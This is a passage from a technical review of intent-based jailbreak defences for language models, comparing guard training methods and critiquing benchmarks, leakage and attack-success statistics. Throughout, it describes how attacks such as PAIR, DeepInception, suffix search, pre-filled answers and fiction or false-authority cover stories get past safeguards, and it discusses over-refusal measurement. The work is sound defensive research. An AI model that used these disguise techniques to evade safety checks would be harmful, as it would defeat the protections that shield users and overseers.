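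With $c^+$ for the preferred output and $c^-$ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(c^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(c^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(c^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(c^- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the supervised model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the model makes the human annotation more likely, and the rejected output less likely, than the frozen copy does.

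In Ferrao and colleagues' experiments, a typical DPO run scored about the same as supervised training alone, which had an average F1 of 0.792. Across ten runs that differed in the sampled intents, label-error DPO averaged 0.795 (standard deviation 0.010) and intent-faithfulness DPO averaged 0.786 (standard deviation 0.013). The higher scores they report, 0.812 for label-error DPO and 0.809 for intent-faithfulness DPO, come from the best of the ten runs for each method, chosen on the validation sets.

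The validation sets came from ToxicChat and AEGIS 2.0, which are also two of the five test benchmarks, although the test prompts were different. The selected label-error run improved most on ToxicChat, did not improve on WildGuardTest and got worse on XSTest. This is what one would expect if much of the gain came from selecting the run on ToxicChat and AEGIS data.

The judge is another weak point for intent-faithfulness DPO. On 100 sampled intents, it agreed with a domain expert on whether to reject the intent 74% of the time, and with a second person 66% of the time. The two people agreed with each other 80% of the time.

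*DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also trained a classifier on intents and corrected it with DPO, but it defines intent very differently. A model labelled the intent in each of its 811,897 examples as normal, risky or attack, where an attack is an unsafe prompt that uses a jailbreak technique. A classifier can learn the attack class by recognising the technique without working out what the user wants, which the AIMS guidelines were written to prevent.

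### Distillation with no, synthetic or human intents

In distillation, a smaller student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. Ferrao and colleagues gave the teacher the correct harm label and had it write reasoning that led to that label, without mentioning that it knew the answer. They compared three versions of the student's training text: reasoning and a label with no intent, the same with an intent the teacher had deduced, and the same with an intent supplied by humans, which the teacher also saw.

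The best student was Gemma-3-12B with human intents and GPT-OSS-120B as its teacher. It averaged 0.822, compared with 0.808 for the same model after supervised training. In nine of the 12 teacher-student combinations, a version with intents beat the version without them, and human intents were best in six of those nine.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the three versions contain intents, so a version with intents would come out best in about eight of 12 combinations even if intents made no difference. Human intents would come out best in about four by chance, and they actually did in six.

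A separate comparison kept the teacher, student and prompts fixed and changed only the annotations. The F1 was 0.800 with the original WildGuardMix labels, 0.811 with human labels, and 0.822 with both human labels and human intents. Switching to human labels and adding human intents therefore each raised F1 by 0.011, which is about the size of the variation between DPO runs.

### Rewarding intents that match the human ones

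The other method was reinforcement learning with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt, the model writes a group of outputs (16 here), and each output $j$ receives a reward $R_j$. Training then raises the probability of outputs that scored above the group's average and lowers that of the others. The model can find its own way of reasoning because it has no example output to copy.

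Each output contained a reasoning passage, an intent and a label. The reward was

$$R = f \times h \times n \times m.$$

- $f$ (format) is 1 for an output in the right format, 0.5 or 0.1 for one with extra text at the end, and 0 if the software cannot read it.
- $h$ (harm label) is 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise.
- $n$ (length) is 1 if the intent is between half and one and a half times as long as the human one, and 0.5 otherwise.
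- $m$ (match) is 1, 0.5 or 0.1, depending on how well the judge thinks the intent matches the human one.

Because the reward multiplies its terms, a wrong label gets zero reward, and a correct label with a badly wrong intent gets at most 0.1. In the comparison version, the reward depended only on format and label, but the model still had to write an intent.

The average F1 was 0.818 with the label reward and 0.836 with the intent reward added, the highest in the study. Untrained GPT-5.4 scored 0.815 and the best dedicated guard model 0.809. The 95% confidence intervals for the two rewards, 0.807 to 0.830 and 0.824 to 0.847, overlap slightly. They account for variation in the test prompts but not between training runs, which affected the DPO results a good deal. When Ferrao and colleagues started GRPO from the supervised model instead of the original Llama, the full reward gave 0.826, a gain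 over the label reward less than half as large.

For jailbreak resistance, the individual benchmarks matter more than the average. The intent reward raised XSTest from 0.904 to 0.958 and ToxicChat from 0.685 to 0.743, but WildGuardTest, which includes many adversarial prompts, fell from 0.871 to 0.863. The reward seems to have made the classifier better at judging ordinary requests that contain alarming words, but there is no sign that it improved detection of disguised harmful requests.

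*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports a related result for a guard model that can explain its decision before or after classifying. Before reinforcement learning, the explanations did not consistently support correct judgements. GRPO helped most when the explanation came first, even though the reward checked the final label, not the explanation's content. Some of GRPO's benefit in AIMS probably also comes from tying the label to the text before it, whatever that text contains.

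### The errors that remained

Ferrao and colleagues examined the supervised Llama model's 61 mistakes on the AIMS validation set, 205 on WildGuardTest and 252 on ToxicChat. On AIMS and WildGuardTest, about two-thirds of the mistakes were harmful prompts that the model labelled safe. On ToxicChat, slightly more than half were safe prompts that it labelled harmful.

When the model missed an attack, the intent it deduced often followed the cover story, repeating framing words such as "hypothetical", "educational" or "researcher" and leaving out the harmful content they concealed. Qwen failed in the same way on the request presented as research for a novel, but this model had been trained on human-written intents. Supervised training on good examples was not enough to prevent the failure, and Intent-FT also relies on supervised training.

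Other errors occurred even when the deduced intent was correct. For the ToxicChat request "Impersonate a data scientist", the supervised model and the GRPO model both gave exactly that as the intent, but the supervised model labelled the request harmful and the GRPO model labelled it safe. The error therefore lay in deciding whether the goal was harmful. An assistant that states a harmful goal and then complies makes the opposite error at the same step.

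At least one of the three other trained models (the two DPO versions and GRPO with the intent reward) gave the right label for 66% of these mistakes on AIMS, 69% on WildGuardTest and 73% on ToxicChat. GRPO was better at recognizing harmless requests, while DPO more often saw through cover stories. These results cover only prompts that the supervised model got wrong. On WildGuardTest, the three models' F1 scores were between 0.851 and 0.863, close to the supervised model's 0.856, so they must have made new mistakes that offset many of the corrections.

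No method corrected about 30% of the mistakes. Some involved disguised prompts that every model misjudged. In one, a supposed civil engineer asked how to remove a large structure in a simulated setting, and every model described the goal as a demolition guide and labelled the prompt safe. Ferrao and colleagues concede that this reading is not obviously incorrect. Other mistakes involved prompts with a reasonable intent but a debatable label, and better intent deduction would not fix these.

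### Reinforcement learning in IntentionReasoner

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IntentionReasoner*, used reinforcement learning in training a guard model. The guard describes possible good and harmful intentions behind a request, chooses one of four labels from "completely unharmful" to "completely harmful", and writes a revised request. It refuses completely harmful requests and passes on a safer version of borderline ones. They built it in three sizes, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

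They first trained it on about 163,000 requests with reasoning, labels and rewrites from DeepSeek-V3, then applied GRPO to 24,000 of the more difficult ones. The reward was a sum:

$$R = R_f + R_c + R_s + R_u + R_l.$$

The reward terms score the format, the label, the safety of the rewritten request, its usefulness and its length, but none measures whether the stated intention is correct. Because the terms are added together, a wrong label removes only part of the reward, and labelling a completely harmful request "borderline harmful" still gets half the label reward.

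Shen and colleagues tested each size of guard on 1,000 attempts, combining 50 harmful requests, five attacks and four assistants. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in these tests and the F1, out of 100, on benchmarks of harmful and harmless requests.

| Guard size | F1, supervised only | F1, with reinforcement learning | ASR, supervised only (%) | ASR, with reinforcement learning (%) |
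|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 92.7 | 97.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 3 billion | 93.3 | 99.2 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 7 billion | 93.8 | 99.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Reinforcement learning improved F1 at every guard size but made the two smaller guards slightly worse against jailbreaks, with eight more successful attacks per 1,000. Shen and colleagues conclude that resistance to jailbreaks comes mainly from supervised training.

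The average changed little, but the success rates of individual attacks changed more. Against the 3-billion-parameter guard, ReNeLLM, an attack that nests the request inside another task, succeeded on average 15% of the time after supervised training and 27% after reinforcement learning. The success rate of FlipAttack, which reverses the text of the request, fell from 8% to 0%. The partial credit for "borderline harmful" may explain the increase for ReNeLLM, since it makes rewriting a nested harmful request more rewarding than it should be, but the results don't confirm this.

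The F1 gains are also hard to interpret. They counted a harmless request as wrongly refused by their own guard only if it labelled the request "completely harmful", but for other guards they counted any wrong label. Another model, WildGuard, judged the safety of rewritten requests for both the reward and the benchmark scores, so the guard may partly have learned to score well with WildGuard. Reinforcement learning did not help on the jailbreak tests, which used a different judge.

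### Why new benchmarks are not held-out families

Ferrao and colleagues call their five benchmarks external, but a benchmark with new topics, users and labelling rules can still contain disguises that are common in the training data. Good results on such a benchmark are useful, but they do not show that a classifier can recognise an unfamiliar disguise.

Some of the benchmarks are not fully unseen either. WildGuardTest comes from the same collection as the AIMS prompts, and other parts of ToxicChat and AEGIS 2.0 were used to choose the final models. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) applies a stricter standard, marking a guard's results as in-domain when its training data shares sources with the tests. By that standard, WildGuardTest, the benchmark most relevant to jailbreaks, is in-domain for AIMS. XSTest and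 OpenAI Moderation are independent of the training data, but neither tests jailbreak attacks.

IntentionReasoner has the same problem. Four of its six benchmarks share a source with its training data. That data includes nearly 76,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, which also supplied Intent-FT's harmful examples. The five attacks in its jailbreak tests are closer to a test of unseen attack families, but WildJailbreak may well contain some of the same disguises.

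Researchers could use AIMS to test transfer by sorting its prompts by type of disguise, training on all types but one, and testing on the one left out. They would have to do the sorting themselves, because the annotators followed instructions to leave the disguise out of the intent.

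## Setting up a test with attacks the model has not seen

An attack can be new to a model in its wording, its disguise or the harm it hides. An attacker can also design one to get around the defence. A model that has only learned to treat stories as suspicious would pass tests of some kinds of novelty and fail others, so anyone testing Intent-FT has to decide which kind to test.

### Degrees of novelty

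Suppose the training data includes the invented café request, a short story whose last scene must contain ten fake customer reviews.

The least novel attack is a new wording of a known disguise. The attacker moves the story to a hotel and changes the sentences, but still asks for a story that ends with ten reviews. A model that refuses has done more than memorise the training prompts, but it may rely on features that all such prompts share. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, built a test of this kind for WildJailbreak, the source of Intent-FT's harmful examples. They took harmful requests that were not in the training data and disguised them with tactics from the pool used for that data. One version of Llama-2-7B, whose only safety training was to refuse disguised harmful prompts, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.0% on this test, compared with 71.0% for a version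 with no safety training. On the hand-written DAN prompts, their ASRs were 44.3% and 66.0%. The tests differ in more than their disguises, but the trained version's low ASR on the first clearly did not predict a low ASR on the second.

A more novel attack uses a new disguise from a known family. The attacker might replace the story with another form of fiction, such as a play script or a role-play game. Resisting these attacks shows that the model recognises fiction as a possible cover, but not that it can work out a goal hidden in some other way, because a general suspicion of fiction would be enough to resist them.

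Researchers sometimes simply call such attacks unseen. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a defence on plain harmful requests, hand-written jailbreaks and suffixes found by GCG's search, then tested it on those three and on six attacks absent from training. Five of the six also use the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens, as GCG does, so only PAIR belongs to a different family.

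An attack from a held-out family uses a disguise other than fiction. For example, the attacker claims to be a fraud investigator who needs sample reviews, or writes the request in code. If the model refuses these attacks, that is the main evidence for the transfer hypothesis, provided that it doesn't also refuse harmless requests in the same disguise. A single held-out family is weak evidence, since it may resemble a training family in a way the researchers overlooked.

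Testing a new kind of harm changes the attack's goal but keeps its disguise. For example, the café story might hide a request for a private person's home address. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) applies this test to a jailbreak detector, using harmful goals that were absent from its calibration, and reports only a small loss of accuracy for most of the models examined. For an intent-trained model, the test shows whether it refuses a goal that its fine-tuning data never showed being refused. The original model must refuse the plain version of the request, or even a perfect intent trace would not help. If the disguise is familiar, the test can't distinguish intent deduction from suspicion of stories, since either would lead to a refusal.

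The hardest test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows that the model states a goal before answering and designs the request around that step. If the model withstands the attack, this shows that the defence holds against an attacker with that knowledge and number of attempts. If it fails, this doesn't disprove transfer, because a model could deduce goals well in ordinary held-out families and still be open to deliberate manipulation. Researchers should at least run each attack from scratch against the defended model, as Obidov and colleagues did with GCG and PAIR. Reusing prompts that worked on the undefended model is a weaker test because the attack gets no feedback from the defence.

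### What WildJailbreak contains

The disguises in Intent-FT's training data determine which of these degrees applies to the attacks on it. Jiang and colleagues started from two public collections of real chatbot conversations and kept 16,854 prompts that drew harmful responses from a lightly safety-trained model. They identified 35 jailbreak tactics by hand and had GPT-4 look for these and others in every prompt. GPT-4 found about 105,000 uses, or 6.3 per prompt, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters of similar tactics.

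GPT-4 or Mixtral-8x7B wrote the 82,728 disguised harmful prompts in WildJailbreak. For each one, the model received a plain harmful request and two to seven tactics for disguising it, drawn from the 500 most common clusters of tactics. Role play, coded language and fictional characters are among the most common themes, and one cluster contains only ways to invent a fictional scenario in which the harmful request seems acceptable.

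Intent-FT's training set has only 100 of these prompts, but it probably includes a wide range of tactics. With an average of 4.5 tactics each, the prompts would contain about 450 in total. If the researchers had drawn evenly from the 500 clusters, about 300 different clusters would appear in the prompts. Even if only one cluster in 20 involved fiction or role play, about 20 of the 100 prompts would use one or the other.

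The table compares the attacks that Yeo and colleagues used with the tactics behind WildJailbreak.

| Test attack | Disguise or method | Related tactics behind WildJailbreak | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | Fixed template of nested fiction | Fictional scenarios and characters | New disguise in a known family |
| PAIR | Another model rewrites the request | Several, including asking for a reply that opens with a set sentence | Mostly known disguises in new wording |
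| Adaptive Attack | Hand-written template and a searched suffix | Discouraging apologies and refusals (template only) | Partly a held-out family |
| Pre-filled answers | Attacker writes the first words of the response | Asking for a reply that opens with a set sentence | New method with a similar effect |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Attacker retrains the model | None | New, but without a disguise |

DeepInception disguises requests as fiction, which the training data almost certainly covers. The overlap with PAIR is harder to measure because PAIR writes new prompts for every request. Jiang and colleagues found 162 clusters of tactics in 400 PAIR prompts. They describe the set opening sentence as PAIR's predominant tactic, and it is also among the 500 most common clusters.

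The suffix in Adaptive Attack is the least familiar disguise. WildJailbreak prompts are fluent English, while a suffix found by search can be a string of unrelated tokens. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Among successful prompts against Vicuna-7B, those made by WildJailbreak's method had an average perplexity of 8.7, and those made by GCG, which searches for suffixes, averaged 4,063.

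Yeo and colleagues left out other attacks that differ from the training data, including GCG and CipherChat, which writes requests in cipher, because they succeeded less than 50% of the time on the undefended models. An attack that succeeds 40% of the time still leaves plenty of room to measure a drop, though skipping the weakest attacks, which leave little to reduce, is a sensible way to save computing time. The omitted attacks would have tested transfer better than another form of fiction.

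IntentionReasoner's jailbreak tests also overlap with its training data. Shen and colleagues trained it partly on WildJailbreak, and nesting a request inside another task, as ReNeLLM does, is one of the 35 tactics that Jiang and colleagues identified by hand.

### Other sources of leakage

Leakage means that information about the test has reached the model through its training. Shared disguises are only one route.

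The training and test data may contain some of the same harmful goals, since Yeo and colleagues tested on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak covers 13 broad categories of harm. Researchers should compare the plain requests in the two sets and remove near-duplicates. This is easy because WildJailbreak includes the plain version of every disguised harmful prompt.

The same kind of model may also have written both sets of attacks. GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B wrote the disguised prompts in WildJailbreak, and PAIR originally used Mixtral-8x7B to write its attacks. Yeo and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4.1-mini, which comes from the same developer as GPT-4. An intent-trained model could learn to recognise how these models write jailbreaks, which would not help against a human attacker. Including some human-written attacks in the test would reveal this problem.

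Leakage can also occur when researchers choose settings. If they pick the learning rate or stopping point that gives the lowest ASR on an attack family, that family is no longer held out, even if none of its prompts were in the training data. Ferrao and colleagues had a similar problem when they used data from two of their test benchmarks to select their best runs.

Finally, the original model may already have been trained on the attack. DeepInception has been public since 2023 and WildJailbreak since 2024, so developers may have used either in safety training. Outsiders usually can't check this, but they can compare two fine-tuned versions of the same original model, because any earlier exposure is the same for both.

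### Splitting by family and rotating the held-out one

A random split of the prompts would put role-play prompts in both the training and test sets, so the test would measure only whether the model can handle new wording. To test transfer, researchers have to leave an entire family of attacks, such as role-play, out of the training data.

This is hard to do with WildJailbreak because each prompt combines several tactics. To hold out fiction, researchers would have to remove every prompt that uses it, even those that rely mainly on another tactic. The recorded tactics are also unreliable. Jiang and colleagues note that the model writing a prompt sometimes left out a tactic it had been given, and their instructions allowed it to add others. Researchers would therefore need to relabel the finished prompts, perhaps with a language model, and have people check a sample.

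Removing every training prompt that contains fiction might also remove many examples of other tactics, because less common tactics often appear alongside dominant ones such as fictional justifications for the request. A cleaner approach is to start from the plain harmful requests and write new disguised prompts using only the attack families allowed in training. These prompts would still need checking, because the model that writes them could add a little fiction without being asked.

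Each attack family should be held out in turn. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) does this with four families of attacks that try to extract a chatbot's system prompt. In each round, it excludes one family from training and validation and tests on that family, with separate harmless prompts for each stage. The detector caught almost every attack in all four rounds. Such uniform results could reflect a general skill, but the four families could also share some obvious feature, so researchers still need to compare the families themselves, even after a full rotation.

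### A control that sees the same prompts

A fall in ASR on a held-out family could come from the disguised prompts in the training data rather than the intent traces. Refusal training on disguised prompts without any traces reduced the ASR of Llama-2-7B on DAN from 66.0% to 44.3%.

Researchers can separate the two causes with a control model trained on the same 100 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, with the same answers but no trace before them. The system prompt, number of epochs and learning rate should also be the same, or researchers should tune each model equally on the training families.

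Yeo and colleagues compared Intent-FT with Safety-FT, a refusal-trained model whose harmful training data had no adversarial instructions. Intent-FT was trained on both traces and disguised prompts, and Safety-FT on neither, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two mattered. Their experiment with a pretrained Llama, trained with and without traces, is closer to what is needed.

For a held-out family $f$, the transfer effect is

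$$T_f = \text{ASR}_f^{\text{control}} - \text{ASR}_f^{\text{intent}},$$

where both models have trained on every family except $f$. A positive value means that the traces gave protection that refusals alone did not. The effect is in percentage points.

The table shows an invented example with 100 harmful requests per family. The rough 95% interval for each transfer effect is

$$T_f \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{n} + \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n}},$$

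where $p_c$ and $p_i$ are the ASRs of the control and the intent-trained model, as fractions, and $n$ is 100.

| Held-out family | Original model, ASR (%) | Control, ASR (%) | Intent-trained, ASR (%) | Transfer effect (points) | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 80 | 30 | 12 | 18 | 7 to 29 |
| False authority | 74 | 35 | 15 | 20 | 8 to 32 |
| Encoded text | 60 | 52 | 49 | 3 | −11 to 17 |
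| Searched suffixes | 66 | 20 | 22 | −2 | −13 to 9 |
| Average | 70 | 34.25 | 24.5 | 9.75 | |

The intent-trained model's average ASR is 45.5 points lower than the original model's, but refusals alone account for 35.75 of those points. The remaining 9.75 points are the transfer effect. That average is a poor summary because nearly all of the effect comes from fiction and false authority, where the attacker surrounds a readable request with a cover story. The traces gave no clear benefit when the request was in code or came with a meaningless suffix.

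The example also shows that the test depends heavily on how families are defined. When fiction was held out, false authority was still in the training data, so the model could have learned about cover stories from it. If the researchers think the two families are alike, they should hold them out together. No set of families is objectively correct, and a claim of transfer is only as strong as the differences between the held-out families and the training families.

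### Harmless requests in the same disguises

To check whether a model is suspicious of elaborate requests in general, researchers need harmless requests that use the same disguises as the harmful ones. In the café example, the harmless counterpart would be a request for the same story in which a character reads one short review aloud.

XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which Yeo and colleagues used to measure over-refusal, does not contain such requests. It has 25 safe questions of each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, definitions and historical events. It also has 200 unsafe questions as contrasts, most of them made by changing a few words in a safe question. For example, a safe question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. Every question is a single English sentence. Some mention video games or fictional characters,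 but none has its purpose hidden inside a scenario.

XSTest suits the problem Röttger and colleagues designed it for. They found that models often react to words such as "kill" and miss the meaning of the sentence. They also warn that although failing part of the test reveals a specific weakness, a model that does well is not necessarily strong in general.

Jiang and colleagues' results show how much XSTest can miss. They wrote 210 harmless prompts with jailbreak tactics (their main text gives the number as 250) and had at least three people confirm that each was harmless. They then trained one version of Llama-2-7B on plain and disguised harmful prompts, with no harmless ones from WildJailbreak. It refused 10.0% of the safe XSTest questions, compared with 8.4% for a version with no safety training. On XSTest alone, the extra training would seem to have barely increased refusals of harmless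 prompts. But the model refused 54.4% of the disguised harmless prompts, compared with 0.8% for the version with no safety training. When the training data also included harmless prompts, both plain and disguised, the model refused only 1.6% of the disguised harmless ones, and its ASR on the disguised harmful ones was still only 1.7%.

This check is especially important for Intent-FT because its benign training records are plain reasoning problems. For every held-out family, the researchers should give disguised harmless requests to both the intent-trained model and the control, and compare refusal rates. In the invented example, suppose the control refuses 10% of harmless fiction requests and the intent-trained model refuses 11%. The 18-point transfer effect for fiction then looks like a real improvement in telling harmful stories from harmless ones. If the rates for false authority are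 12% and 31%, most of the 20-point gain there could come from the model refusing more often whenever a user mentions their job.

### What the judge counts as a success

Yeo and colleagues counted only a score of 10 out of 10 as a successful attack, so a response that scored 9 had the same effect on the ASR as an outright refusal. When PAIR attacked Llama protected by Intention Analysis, for example, the ASR was 32% but the average score was 7.0, so the other 68% averaged about 5.6, well above the score of a refusal.

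A strict threshold is reasonable for measuring complete failures, but it could misstate the transfer effect if one model tends to refuse outright and the other gives partial answers. Reporting the ASR at a few thresholds, along with the average score, would show whether the conclusion depends on the cut-off.

Some attacks also include their own judge, which selects the attempt that counts. PAIR did much better in experiments by Jiang and colleagues than in the original tests of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for comparing attacks, and they attribute this to the judge. HarmBench used one based on Mixtral-8x7B, which often failed to identify the successful attempts, while Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4 together with a second classifier. Weaker selection makes every defence look better, so the attacks on the control and the intent-trained model must use the same judge.

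Researchers should also check the final judge's labels against human labels. Obidov and colleagues report that their judge, WildGuard, agreed with human annotators 97.22% of the time. For an intent-trained model, researchers should give the judge only the answer, without the trace, because the trace may describe a harmful goal in detail and the judge could misclassify that as compliance.

Refusals are also hard to count. Yeo and colleagues measured over-refusal by searching for refusal phrases. Röttger and colleagues compared this method with human annotation on their safe questions. For GPT-4, people counted 8.4% of responses as full or partial refusals, while phrase matching gave 13.2%. One of the errors was a sympathetic reply to a user whose hamster had died, which began with "I'm sorry". Traces could cause more such errors, since they discuss what the user wants and whether anything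 is wrong with it.

### How many attempts the attack gets

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives attacks the same number of queries against every defence, and a test of transfer should do the same. Budgets often differ a lot between attacks. In the tests of Intent-FT, PAIR had up to 45 attempts per request (three rounds of 15 in parallel), Adaptive Attack had up to 1,000 steps, and DeepInception had one fixed prompt. A lower ASR for DeepInception than for PAIR is therefore weak evidence about which disguise is harder to see through.

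If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the ASR after $k$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Real attempts are not independent, but the formula shows how the budget affects the ASR. With $p$ at 2%, a single attempt gives an ASR of 2% and 45 attempts give about 60%. A large budget can also hide an improvement. If a defence halves $p$ from 20% to 10%, the ASR after 45 attempts falls only from almost 100% to 99%. Researchers should therefore report the ASR at several budgets, as Yeo and colleagues did in an appendix for PAIR and Adaptive Attack.

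Attacks given the same number of attempts can still differ in strength. Adaptive Attack normally searches for a suffix that raises the probability of a particular opening token in the response. This measure doesn't work on an Intent-FT model, which opens every response with a trace, so Yeo and colleagues had the search look for refusal phrases instead. That signal is much coarser because it shows whether the model refused but not whether the attempts are getting closer to succeeding.

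A control without traces would face the better-guided search, which alone would raise its ASR and cause the transfer effect to be overestimated. One remedy is to run the coarser search against both models and report the results alongside those from the strongest search available for each.

### How much 100 requests can show

An ASR from 100 requests is an estimate of what would happen with many more. The usual way to show the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, but the simplest formula gives a width of zero when no attack succeeds, which would suggest perfect certainty. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For an observed ASR of $\hat p$ (as a fraction) on $n$ requests, with $z = 1.96$, it is

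$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

If no attacks succeed, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is $z^2/(n+z^2)$. For 100 requests this is $3.84/103.84$, or about 3.7%, so a defence that blocks all 100 attacks could fail about one time in 27. Researchers would need at least 381 requests, all blocked, to bring the upper limit below 1%. In the invented example, the intent-trained model's ASR of 12% on fiction has an interval from 7.0% to 19.8%.

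Yeo and colleagues give no confidence intervals for their main results. Obidov and colleagues tested 235 prompts per attack and report standard errors of up to 3.3 points in their adaptive tests. A standard error of 3.3 points gives a 95% interval that extends more than six points either way.

When the control and the intent-trained model are tested on the same requests, a paired test such as McNemar's is usually better than comparing two separate confidence intervals. It uses only the requests on which the two models' results differ, so it can often detect a smaller transfer effect with the same data.

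These intervals account only for the choice of requests. They leave out variation between training runs, which can be large, as the ten DPO runs of Ferrao and colleagues showed. Repeating the fine-tuning several times with different samples of 100 harmful records would measure that variation, and would take little compute with a training set this small. The intervals also leave out the choice of disguises. DeepInception applies a single template to every request, so 100 requests test one disguise 100 times. For a claim about unseen attacks in general, the number of independent attack families matters more than the number of requests, and four or five families is a very small sample.

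## Results on attacks outside the training set

Yeo and colleagues ran their attacks on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They compared each Intent-FT model with the original model and with the same model under other defences, five for Llama and Qwen and four for GPT-4.1-mini. None of the training examples came from the test attacks, although PAIR and DeepInception use disguises that the training data probably covers.

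Three of the other defences are prompts: Intention Analysis, Self-Reminder and In-Context Defense. Self-Reminder puts a reminder to be responsible before and after the request, and In-Context Defense shows the model two harmful requests with refusals before the real request. The other two involve training. Safety-FT trains the model to refuse plain harmful requests. Backdoor-Align, designed to counter harmful fine-tuning, trains the model to answer safely when a secret string of 150 random tokens appears in the system prompt. Yeo and colleagues didn't test Backdoor-Align on GPT-4.1-mini.

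### Attack success rates

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for the most relevant defences, with the average harmfulness score out of 10 in brackets. OpenAI doesn't let customers pre-fill answers, so GPT-4.1-mini has no result for that attack.

| Model | Defence | PAIR | DeepInception | Adaptive Attack | Pre-filled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 88 (9.4) | 49 (7.4) | 90 (9.6) | 41 (6.6) |
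| | Intention Analysis | 32 (7.0) | 0 (1.1) | 17 (3.4) | 10 (3.1) |
| | Refusal training | 98 (10.0) | 37 (6.4) | 92 (9.9) | 23 (4.4) |
| | Intent-FT | 19 (3.8) | 0 (1.1) | 7 (1.7) | 3 (1.6) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 99 (9.9) | 63 (8.3) | 99 (10.0) | 56 (7.4) |
| | Intention Analysis | 89 (9.7) | 0 (1.2) | 92 (9.9) | 36 (5.6) |
| | Refusal training | 100 (10.0) | 5 (2.3) | 94 (9.7) | 61 (7.8) |
| | Intent-FT | 22 (4.0) | 6 (2.1) | 49 (7.5) | 3 (1.3) |
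| GPT-4.1-mini | None | 98 (9.9) | 86 (9.1) | 63 (7.1) | – |
| | Intention Analysis | 60 (8.0) | 0 (1.0) | 48 (5.4) | – |
| | Refusal training | 96 (9.8) | 69 (8.2) | 48 (5.4) | – |
| | Intent-FT | 40 (6.5) | 0 (1.5) | 0 (1.0) | – |

The most impressive result is the fall in PAIR's success rate. Averaged over the three models, PAIR succeeded on 95% of requests with no defence, 98% after refusal training, 60% with Intention Analysis and 27% after Intent-FT. These differences are too large to come from the choice of 100 requests, and the attacker and the judge were the same throughout.

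The benefit of fine-tuning over prompting depended on the model. On Llama, prompting with Intention Analysis reduced PAIR's ASR to 32%, and Intent-FT's ASR was 13 points lower, with a rough 95% interval of 1 to 25 points. On Qwen, prompting hardly helped, and Intent-FT's ASR was 67 points lower than with prompting.

PAIR still succeeded on 40% of requests against GPT-4.1-mini, about twice as often as against the two smaller models. The researchers trained this model on ten benign records for every harmful one, instead of five, which may have weakened the effect. The attacker was also GPT-4.1-mini, but without the fine-tuning, and a model may be better at finding prompts that work on a closely related model.

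DeepInception is a poor test of Intent-FT because other defenses also block it. Intention Analysis stopped it on all three models, and Self-Reminder held its success rate to 5% on Llama, 11% on Qwen and 0% on GPT-4.1-mini. On Qwen, refusal training held it to 5% without showing the model any disguised requests, compared with 6% for Intent-FT. Yeo and colleagues call DeepInception the weakest of their attacks and attribute this to its single fixed template.

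Against pre-filled answers, Intent-FT brought the ASR down to 3% on both open models, partly thanks to the opening tag.

### Adaptive Attack and the 50% claim

Adaptive Attack gave the least consistent results. After Intent-FT, it succeeded on 7% of requests on Llama, 49% on Qwen and 0% on GPT-4.1-mini. With Backdoor-Align on Llama, Adaptive Attack succeeded on 0% of requests, but PAIR succeeded on 96%.

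Yeo and colleagues claim in their abstract that no single attack exceeded a 50% success rate. The claim depends on the 49% rate for Qwen, which was measured on 100 requests and has a 95% interval of about 39% to 59%. Another 100 requests of the same kind could easily have put the rate above 50%.

Qwen's average score of 7.5 out of 10 casts further doubt on it. If 49 responses scored 10, the other 51 must have averaged about 5.1, while a refusal should score close to 1. Many of the responses counted as successful defences must therefore have contained some harmful content. For PAIR, the same calculation gives the remaining responses an average of about 4.2 on GPT-4.1-mini and 2.3 on both Llama and Qwen, so the two open models mostly refused when PAIR failed.

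A different judge might have changed the results considerably. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compares three evaluation procedures on the same eight attacks and three models. The average ASR was 68.3% under one procedure, 20.0% under another and 26.8% under the third. The ranking of the attacks also changed, but the overall ranking of the models did not reverse in these experiments. Yeo and colleagues' comparisons between defences are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage, including the 50%.

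Adaptive Attack was also weaker against Intent-FT than against the other defences, because only refusal phrases guided its search. The 49% on Qwen and the 0% on GPT-4.1-mini may therefore underestimate what the attack could do with a better objective.

This attack also tests unfamiliar suffixes less directly than it might seem to. According to Yeo and colleagues, the hand-written template alone succeeds more than 70% of the time on undefended models, before any search. This can't be true of GPT-4.1-mini, where the full attack reached only 63%. The template is in ordinary English and consists largely of rules against refusing. If it accounts for most of the attack's success, a low ASR shows mainly that the model resisted those rules.

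### The attacks left out

Besides GCG and CipherChat, Yeo and colleagues left out AutoDAN and few-shot attacks because each succeeded less than half the time on undefended models. In few-shot attacks, the prompt contains examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

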